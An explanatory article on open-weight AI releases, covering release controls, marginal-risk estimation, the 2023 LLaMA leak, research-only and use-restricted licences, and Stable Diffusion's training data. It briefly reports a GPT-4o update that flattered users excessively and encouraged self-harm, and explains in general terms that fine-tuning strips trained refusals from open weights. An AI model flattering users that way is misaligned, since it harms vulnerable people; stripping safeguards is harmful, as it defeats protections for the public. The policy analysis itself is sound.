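# Open-weight AI models and misuse: release controls, research-only licences and the evidence on added risk

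## What open-weight release is and how it can be controlled

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to a request. A large language model has billions of them, stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, study it, train it further and pass it on without asking the developer. Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gpt-oss from OpenAI are all open-weight models. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders can use it only through a service.

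Companies and journalists often loosely call open-weight models "open source". Open source software normally comes with its source code and a licence with few restrictions. Most developers of open-weight models withhold their training data and training code, and some attach conditions. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review with more than 100 expert advisers, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give Llama as an example. Meta supplies the code for running the model but withholds the code for training it and sets restrictive terms. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and change a model.

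Open-weight release lets people use a model without paying what it cost to develop. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million, and the leading models of 2026 cost hundreds of millions to develop. Avoiding these costs benefits fraudsters as well as hospitals and universities.

### From hosted access to public download

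Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of release, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next is hosted access through one application, as with the image generator Midjourney. A developer may then open an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model. It may also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The next step is to release the weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4. The research collaboration BigScience released the weights, data and code for BLOOM, but restricted how the model could be used. A fully open model comes with all of these and has no such restrictions.

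Vetted download sits between hosted fine-tuning and public download. The developer sends the weights only to applicants it has approved, often researchers. Some developers widen access in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI co-wrote, describes how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered broader access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from another open-weight developer, Thinking Machines, recommends hosted fine-tuning as a separate stage. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than a plain API does, but the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

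A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but it cannot undo the release.

### Why developers publish weights

The case for open weights rests on uses that a hosted service supports badly or not at all, most clearly research. Researchers need the weights to study how a model processes information internally, and an API does not expose them. Nor can anyone repeat an experiment on a hosted model once the company has retired it. Some studies also need a model without safety filters, such as the simulations of human behaviour cited by Kapoor and colleagues, which have to include toxic speech. Safety research has benefited too. According to Thinking Machines, researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly.

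Hospitals and banks can keep their records private by running an open-weight model on their own machines instead of sending data to a third party. Cost matters to nearly everyone else, and a small firm can save money by starting from a capable model instead of training one, and by using a cheap specialised version for routine work. It can also adapt the model to a language or profession that the original developer did not serve.

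*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers, also argues that open models support competition and independence. Many companies can build on, host and sell the same model, so a customer need not depend on one supplier or lose what it has built when it leaves. The letter adds that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can inspect and adapt. There is some evidence for this last point. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.

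Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies behind the letter, including Amazon, chipmaker NVIDIA and, later, OpenAI. Several of them sell the chips and cloud services on which open models run, so the letter is best read as advocacy, though it concedes that developers cannot control weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace. The benefits of open weights are also limited. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to help competition among applications but hardly at all in the concentrated markets for chips and computing. Researchers also need the training data to trace a model's bias to its source, and open-weight releases usually don't include it.

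### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts its own model has a set of controls over misuse, and publication affects each of them differently.

Monitoring is the first control a developer loses when it releases a model's weights. Every request to a hosted model passes through the company's servers, so the company can log it, look for patterns of abuse and, if it checks identities, connect those patterns to a customer. People run open-weight models on their own hardware, on rented general-purpose cloud machines, or through an inference provider, a company that runs such models and sells access to them. By default, the developer cannot see how the model is used in any of these settings. An inference provider knows which models it is running and could agree to watch for misuse, but no company is in a position to do so when someone runs a model on a sufficiently powerful computer at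 home.

Filters are separate programs that check a model's requests and answers. A developer can publish them alongside the weights, but a user who holds the model can trivially disable them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Filters remain useful to an honest business that builds a product on the model and wants to prevent accidents. Refusals are trained into the weights, so they come with the download, but a user can remove them by training the model further. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work laborious. People have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to remove safeguards. Even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals.

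A developer cannot ban people who download a model's weights, because they do not need an account with the developer to run the model. Hosting sites and inference providers can still check their own customers and ban them.

Patches are much less effective once a model's weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI removed the flawed version from its service by restoring the earlier one. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If OpenAI published a corrected gpt-oss, it could not make anyone switch, and products built on the old weights would keep the old flaws.

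Hosting sites can take down an open-weight model after its release, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who may not look much further. Removal does not affect copies already on private disks, however, and anyone who has one can share it again through file-sharing networks.

In practice, a closed developer's controls let some misuse through. A request to find a flaw in software may come from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote it, and the wording will often be identical. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that closed release is safe. How much protection is lost by publishing a model's weights depends on how much the controls provided, which varies with the kind of misuse.

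### The four controls that remain

Once central control is gone, four kinds of release control are left: choosing what to release, vetting recipients, licence terms and law.

A determined wrongdoer can ignore every control on an open-weight model except the developer's choice of what to release. A developer can hold a model back, publish a weaker one, or remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues rank this filtering among the most durable defences, because models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning much better than models repaired after training. However, a user can still supply the missing information when using the model. Casper and colleagues report that filtering sharply reduced knowledge of biological hazards in several studies but did not work in one, on gpt-oss. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because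 attacking a system takes much the same skills as defending it.

Vetting recipients keeps weights from people who fail a check of identity or purpose. But each approved recipient holds a complete copy, so one person among thousands can make the weights public, carelessly or deliberately. Meta's first LLaMA model became public this way in March 2023.

Licence terms come in two main forms. A research-only licence permits study and experiment but forbids commercial use. A use-restricted licence permits commercial use but forbids specified harmful uses, which might include fraud, harassment or weapons work. Neither makes misuse technically harder. Licences deter people with something to lose, such as a company with lawyers and a reputation, and these tend to be the users who worried the developer least. Kapoor and colleagues say use restrictions are hard to enforce and easy for malicious actors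 to ignore. People who modify a model and upload the result also do not always carry over its restrictions, a problem known as licence drift.

Law can apply to people whom a licence cannot bind, including those who never accepted its terms. It can put duties on the developer before release, on hosting sites and inference providers, on businesses that deploy the model, and on the person who commits the harm. Enforcement still requires someone identifiable within a jurisdiction. Bengio and colleagues note that it remains unclear who should be responsible for the harm when one party publishes a model and another modifies it for a harmful purpose.

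Licences and laws often contain a research carve-out, an exemption for work done as research. This is reasonable, because rules that stop misuse can also stop the people who study it. But the exemption depends on the user's purpose. A doctoral student and a fraudster download the same file, and a user whose purpose later changes does not need to download it again.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

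Whether any of these controls is worth its cost depends on how much harm the release would add. Writers on the subject call this quantity marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm can be broken down further into the product of the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. A release can raise any of the three. Uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, mostly affects the chance of success.

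Marginal risk is difficult to estimate because it requires knowing what would happen without the model. In an invented example, 1,000 people each attempt a certain fraud once a year, and each success costs the victim $10,000. With help from a new open-weight model, 80 succeed, and victims lose $800,000 in total. The marginal risk of releasing the model depends on what the fraudsters would otherwise have used.

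| What fraudsters use without the release | Successes per 1,000 | Expected loss without the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 20 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| The best existing open model | 70 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 30 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

The same model adds $600,000 of harm or $100,000, depending on what it is compared with. The search-engine row measures the harm added by all AI of this kind. The row for the existing open model measures what one more release adds when the others are already available. The closed-model row measures the harm added by publishing the weights instead of hosting the model, on the unstated assumption that fraudsters who run into the safeguards have nowhere else to go. If the best existing open model is a free download, they will use that instead, 70 will succeed, and the added harm will fall from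 $500,000 to $100,000.

That seems to settle the matter in favour of the middle row for a developer deciding about a single release, provided wrongdoers would use the existing model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar argument, that a company may relax its safeguards when a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones, and finds that it depends on conditions that may not hold. Wrongdoers have to know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. The same doubts apply to a new open model. Suppose it is no more capable than the table assumes but much easier to run, so that 1,200 people try the fraud instead of 1,000. The expected loss rises to $960,000, and the marginal risk against the existing open model rises from $100,000 to $260,000, an increase that a test of capability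 alone would miss.

In 2026, Thinking Machines used existing open models as the baseline when deciding whether to publish the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Before release, it ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and tested versions that it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It also considered whether the models' ease of use or customisation might make harmful capability more accessible. The results were in line with those for open models already available, and the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk. This is decent evidence about the middle row, but it doesn't show how much risk the existing open models had already added.

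*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, warns against judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one, because small increases in risk can add up across releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already released. It recommends that developers state which comparison they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that added risk should be expressed as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths would be catastrophic for heart attacks but barely noticeable for shark attacks.

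### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

The idea of judging open models by marginal risk owes much to the 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, who adapted a method from computer security. An analysis of a given kind of misuse should, on their account, go through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state have different resources.
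2. Establish the existing risk, as it stands without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper came out of a debate in which people repeatedly failed to address each other's arguments. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a plain summary by the same team, gives an example. In October 2023, researchers at MIT studied what open language models could tell a malicious user about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that society should avoid the spread of model weights. They had not compared the models' answers with what the same user could find on the web. When the research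 organisation RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, with the models of the time, people who had a language model did not do significantly better than people who had only the internet. Because the MIT study skipped the second step, assessing the risk that already exists without open models, its conclusion on the fourth, the risk that open models add, was guesswork.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the steps in their framework and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the six studies wrong, but that an incomplete study cannot show on its own that open models add risk. They also applied the framework to two cases. They found considerable marginal risk for non-consensual sexual images of real people. Open image models could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, needed far less skill than photo-editing software,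 and ran on a laptop or a phone, which made defence look difficult. They found low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years.

The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh added harm against the benefits of openness and covers only kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. Its results can also become outdated. The low estimate of added risk from software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic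 gave the model first to a small group of trusted organisations so that they could prepare their defences, which is possible only while the weights are private.

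## LLaMA, a model released for research only

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model it tried to limit to researchers by vetting everyone who asked for it. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and was unusually capable for its size. Meta's researchers wrote, in a passage Willison (2023) quoted on the day of the announcement, that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests despite being ten times smaller. They added that LLaMA could run on a single graphics processor, so a university group could afford to study it. Anyone else who obtained the files could also afford to run it.

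### Case-by-case vetting and the leak

Meta released LLaMA under a non-commercial research licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It reviewed applications individually from academics, people affiliated with government bodies and civil society groups, and industrial laboratories. Applicants had to agree to the licence, and Meta sent those it approved a link to download the complete weights. It then relied on each recipient to keep the files private.

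Applications opened on 24 February, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On 3 March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

In an interview, Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), described what happened next. The torrent was slow, so Presser looked through the part that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's servers. Whoever made the torrent had apparently included the link by accident. Presser published it, and Meta disabled it within two hours. Ninety minutes later, Presser had put a full copy on a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads.

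Presser inferred from the link that the leaker was an approved applicant and not a Meta employee. This is plausible, though an approved applicant could also have passed the link to someone else. Presser also thought Meta could identify the person by matching the link against its records. Developers could make tracing easier by marking each copy, as film studios do with the copies they send to critics. Tracing cannot undo a leak, but the prospect of being identified may deter people from leaking a model.

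Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this kind of control is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approved recipient independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. The chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. To keep the risk at 10% with 1,000 recipients, the chance of each one leaking it would have to be about 1 in 9,500. Careful vetting lowers the risk per person, but a research release is useful mainly because many people can take part, and each additional person raises the total risk.

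In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but said the release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. People who respected the licence were still waiting for approval to use weights that others already had.

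### What the takedown requests achieved

Within days of the leak, Meta began asking websites to remove LLaMA. In one notice to the code-hosting site GitHub, dated 20 March, Meta (2023), acting through a contractor, claimed rights over LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove Presser's repository. The contractor added that most of other users' copies of the repository probably infringed those rights too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. Hosting sites usually act on such notices without deciding whether copyright covers model weights.

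The action was less effective than the number suggests. Presser's repository offered a script that fetched the weights from another server, so removing it and its copies made the weights less convenient to download but did not delete them, and the torrents kept circulating. The removal also came 17 days after the leak. By 14 March, Willison had already noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that the model could run on an old Google phone, at about a second per word or word fragment.

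The takedowns probably did more to discourage companies and universities. The researchers who built on LLaMA next showed such caution most clearly.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

Meta released LLaMA as a base model, which continues a piece of text but has not learned to follow instructions. For several days people on Twitter thought it was poor. Presser found that the default settings in Meta's text-generation code caused much of the problem, and got far better results after changing them. On 6 March Presser predicted that someone would turn LLaMA into a personal ChatGPT within two years.

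A week later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University produced a rough version, *Alpaca*. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people. They gave examples from this set to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, and had it generate about 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results, which took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100.

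In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They acknowledged that the test was limited and found that Alpaca was more prone to inventing facts than the OpenAI model. Alpaca matched a much larger assistant's style more closely than its knowledge. Even so, anyone with the LLaMA weights and $600 could now have a usable chatbot with no company supervising it.

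Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms barred the use of its output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. They published the data and the recipe but asked Meta for guidance before publishing the weights. Later Stanford released a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's parameters and LLaMA's, which a user has to add to the original LLaMA weights to obtain Alpaca. This arrangement respected Meta's licence, since only approved researchers were supposed to have the original weights, but the leak had already made them available to anyone.

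The team also ran a public demonstration with a content filter and a hidden statistical watermark in the model's answers. They soon took it down, citing hosting costs and the filter's weaknesses. The demonstration was the only use of Alpaca they could supervise, and the training recipe and data remained public after it closed. Taori and colleagues had recognised that people could avoid both protections by training their own version. They justified publication partly by arguing that the method was so simple that releasing the data and code added little further risk once they had described it. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but it depended on people being able to get LLaMA.

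Other groups followed within weeks. On 30 March a team mainly from American universities announced Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The team put the training cost at around $300. They also reported that Vicuna reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they used another language model, GPT-4, to score the answers and called the test unscientific. They too first published their weights as a difference from LLaMA's. A large community learned from these projects how to fine-tune a model cheaply, and the method worked on any base model, not only Meta's.

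### Open reproductions remove the legal obstacle

A business that wanted to sell a product based on Alpaca or Vicuna was still bound by Meta's licence. But the licence did not prevent others from training their own weights, and Meta had described in its paper how it built LLaMA and which public sources the training text came from. A group led by the company Together used that description to assemble a similar collection of text, called RedPajama. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then trained models of the same design on it from scratch. They released these models in May and June 2023 as OpenLLaMA, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

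OpenLLaMA contained none of Meta's parameters, so Meta's research-only terms did not apply to it. It did not solve the other legal problem that Taori and colleagues had identified, the use of OpenAI's output as training data. To avoid this, developers needed instructions from another source. The software company Databricks published one such set in April 2023, with 15,000 examples written by its employees.

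None of this required the leaked weights, because a group with enough computing power could reproduce a smaller LLaMA from the published paper. The leak mattered because it let thousands of people experiment in March without waiting for a reproduction, and because their experiments showed how useful one would be.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak regrettable but predictable (Hawley, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the weights would spread with so little protection, and that it appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand.

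The senators did not oppose open models in general, and accepted that full access allows research that closed systems make difficult and that concentrating AI in a few companies could hurt competition. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, how it had tried to prevent wider circulation, and what it had done since to track misuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment on Meta's computers, either of which would have kept the weights under Meta's control.

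The senators asked for answers by 15 June. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". No written reply from Meta appears to be public, and the number of people it approved is unknown.

Six weeks after the letter, Meta stopped restricting its models to researchers. Its *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), dated 18 July, let businesses as well as researchers use a new and better generation of models. Companies whose services had more than 700 million users needed separate permission, a condition that in effect applied only to Meta's largest rivals. The accompanying policy banned uses including warfare, espionage and weapons development. Meta no longer tried to judge each applicant's research, so it relied on users to obey these terms.

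### Llama in Chinese military research

The ban on military use drew public attention on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The report described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from two institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had fine-tuned a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and analysing intelligence, and hoped later to use it for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They did not say whether it had been put into service.

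It is uncertain which licence the military researchers broke. Pomfret and Pang named the base model as Llama 2 13B but gave its release date as February 2023, when the original LLaMA appeared. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call it "LLaMA-13B", the name of the original, in the abstract of the paper itself, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, describes the researchers' model as based on Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first LLaMA. The original therefore seems more likely. If so, the researchers used a model that Meta had meant only for vetted applicants, and they probably got it from one of the many unauthorised copies.

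Other Chinese defence researchers clearly used Llama 2, which the ban on military use covered. Cheung, who calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", describes work at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC, where Llama 2 helped to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat and raised the score for successful jamming by roughly 25 to 31%. Researchers linked to the arms manufacturer NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises.

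Meta's policy director, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorised and against Meta's policy. A spokesperson added, in a statement reported in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT achieved much, because its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogues, while most language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments. That comparison is weak because the trillions are used in a model's original training, which Meta had already paid for, and Stanford had changed LLaMA's behaviour considerably with 52,000 examples.

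ChatBIT's evaluation gives better reasons to doubt its importance. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Vicuna-13B, which was by then more than a year old, and it scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A model trained on military dialogues should beat a general one on military questions, and matching wording is a poor guide to whether intelligence analysis is sound. The claim in press reports that ChatBIT outperformed models about 90% as capable as OpenAI's best appears to come from the Vicuna team's unscientific comparison of Vicuna with ChatGPT.

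Later evidence suggests that the PLA did not depend on Meta. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, drew on Chinese military articles, patent applications and procurement records. Haver judged it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had built intelligence tools on models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience as well as on Chinese ones, and that the PLA rapidly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025. OpenAI's inclusion matters because its models were closed at the time. Haver says it remains unclear how useful any of these tools are to the PLA. By 2025, at least, withholding Llama would have made little difference to the PLA, because it could get most of the same capabilities from Chinese companies.

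On the Monday after the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US defence and security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. One contractor, Scale AI, was already fine-tuning Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that an open standard for AI would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that it should be an American one. NDTV reported that the decision was an exception to Meta's ban on military use, and that Meta extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

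Meta was probably preparing the announcement before the Reuters report appeared, since it is unlikely to have arranged partnerships with 14 companies over a weekend. The announcement changed the restriction to allow approved governments and their contractors some of the uses that the ChatBIT researchers had in mind. Other armies were barred only by Meta's terms, because anyone could still download the weights.

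### Predicted harm and known harm

In the spring of 2023 many people expected the leak to do damage. CyberScoop described spam and disinformation as the most immediate possibilities, and said that someone with enough skill could fine-tune the model to help write malware or explain how to build explosives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about unknown abilities than about any particular misuse. Clark wrote that the more widely such models spread, the greater the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability. Blumenthal and Hawley listed fraud, malware, harassment and violations of privacy as risks.

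The senators supported their concern by noting that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretended to be someone's son and asked for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA had little or no training to refuse requests, which is normal for a base model, but not how much it helped fraudsters, who can write a short note themselves. Any uplift would have come from producing thousands of notes cheaply or in a language the fraudster writes badly, and nobody had measured that.

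After three months, the senators could cite only minor cases of actual misuse. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca's demo had given false and troubling answers before Stanford closed it. ChatBIT is a more serious use if its makers did start from the original LLaMA, but there is no evidence that it has affected a military operation. None of these accounts links a substantial fraud, cyberattack or disinformation campaign to the leaked weights.

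This is less reassuring than it may seem, because a fraudulent email carries no record of which model wrote it, criminals have no reason to disclose their tools, and Meta could not see how people used the copies. Some harm almost certainly went unrecorded. A better reason to believe the total was modest is that people had other tools. LLaMA was crude by later standards, and the senators themselves noted that people were already misusing ChatGPT for phishing, malware and fraud.

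How much harm the leak added also depends on what Meta would have done without it. If Meta would have released Llama 2 in July anyway, the leak gave wrongdoers a head start of about four and a half months with a weaker model. If the leak and the enthusiasm that followed persuaded Meta to stop vetting, then some of the effects of its later releases, good and bad, were also consequences of the leak. Meta has not said enough about its decision to show which is true. Fortune (2023) reported within days of the leak that the company would not abandon its open research practices, which suggests that it was already committed to openness.

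### Meta's release policy by 2026

Meta continued to publish weights under its own use-restricted licences, up to and including Llama 4 in April 2025. That July Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, the first of a new line of models, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta thus no longer releases its strongest models openly by default.

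The older Llama weights remain in circulation, and Meta still tries to control how people use them. In May 2026 a software project removed altered versions of Llama from its pages after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, Techyon reported.

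## Stable Diffusion and a licence that forbids misuse

Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into an image, became public in August 2022, six months before LLaMA. The British company Stability AI and its research partners let anyone download the weights without being vetted and build products on them, as long as the user respected a list of forbidden uses. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence that sets these terms, replaced an earlier text that had offered the weights for research only. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License.

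### What the licence allows and forbids

The licence gives every user a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the model. A business can sell a product built on Stable Diffusion or run the model as a paid service, and the licensor claims no rights in the images users generate with it.

An attachment to the licence lists 11 forbidden uses, including breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, harassing people, spreading falsehoods to harm someone, giving medical advice and predicting whether a person will commit a crime. The list does not mention sexual images of adults made without their consent, so a licensor would have to treat these as harassment or, where the law bans them, as illegal use.

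Anyone who distributes the model, or a modified version of it, must include the same restrictions in their agreement with the next user. This duty also applies to a company that only offers the model through a website. A separate model trained on Stable Diffusion's output to imitate it also counts as a modified version. Contractor's *Responsible AI licenses* gives the example of a company that turns BLOOM, which has a similar licence, into a commercial chatbot. The company can sell the chatbot on its own terms, but those terms must include BLOOM's restrictions.

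The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, and users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither term has any practical effect on a copy running offline.

### The case for use restrictions

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued for such licences two years before Stable Diffusion. They said that ethical guidelines were hard to enforce and legislation lagged behind the technology, so developers who worried about misuse needed an option between publishing a model without conditions and withholding it. A licence could provide that option because existing copyright and contract law would let a developer sue a user who broke its terms. Contractor and colleagues also expected the terms to deter large organisations without any lawsuit.

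They acknowledged that the licensor has to discover a violation and then pursue it, and that some uses leave few traces. They also mentioned the licence of JSON, a common data format, which says people shall use the software "for Good, not Evil", a condition most users can persuade themselves they meet.

Many developers adopted the idea. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, counted the models on Hugging Face with a RAIL licence. The number rose from 209 in September 2022, or 1% of all licensed models, to 41,700 in January 2024, or 24%. Image generators were the most common type, which the team attributed to Stable Diffusion's use of the licence. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues found that the share had fallen to 12.1% by May 2025. The number of models with a RAIL licence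 had nearly doubled, to roughly 78,000, but the total number of licensed models had grown faster.

RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face*, a 2026 scan of about 2.9 million models, ranked this family of licences third, behind Apache and MIT, two standard open source licences that forbid no particular uses. Almost 70% of the models had no licence. The scan did not measure whether anyone obeyed the restrictions.

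### A research dataset in a commercial product

Stable Diffusion's training data also came out of research. The developers used parts of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned images assembled by the non-profit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) explain in *LAION-5B* that they started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted images together with the short descriptions that websites attach to them. They used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each description fitted its image and discarded the poor matches, about 90% of some 50 billion pairs. They tried to filter out illegal images, but mostly labelled and kept pornographic and offensive ones so that other researchers could study how to clean such data.

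Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended that LAION-5B, in its current form, be used only for academic research. They advised against deploying models trained on it without careful investigation. Access to the dataset did not depend on following this advice. The paper did not appear until October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion's release, and it listed the model among the dataset's uses.

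Stability AI had helped pay for the dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. Stability AI (2023) told Congress that developers could build its open models into new applications and offer them to users as hosted services. Midjourney, a closed commercial service, also drew on LAION's data, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data, so it is hard to establish how much newer image generators rely on LAION's.

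Keeping offensive images makes sense in a dataset for people who study filtering, but a company that trains an image generator on the same dataset risks getting a model that produces such images.

### The Stanford search and LAION's response

On 20 December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel compared the dataset with lists of known abuse images. Child-protection organisations store these images as hashes, or digital fingerprints, so that others can search for them without seeing them. Cryptographic hashes match only identical files, while Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also recognise slightly altered copies. Thiel then used machine-learning classifiers and a search for similar images to find candidates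 that were not on the lists.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The researchers did not view the images. They reported matches to the authorities' clearing house in the United States, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible.

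The validated images make up about one in 5.8 million entries, and Thiel did not claim they explained what the models could do. A model trained on pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two. Thiel thought the illegal images probably still had some influence, and that repeated copies reinforced the likenesses of particular victims. The finding is therefore better evidence of careless data collection than of why Stable Diffusion can produce abuse images.

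LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. LAION (2024) later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. But 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such images in their data as early as 2021.

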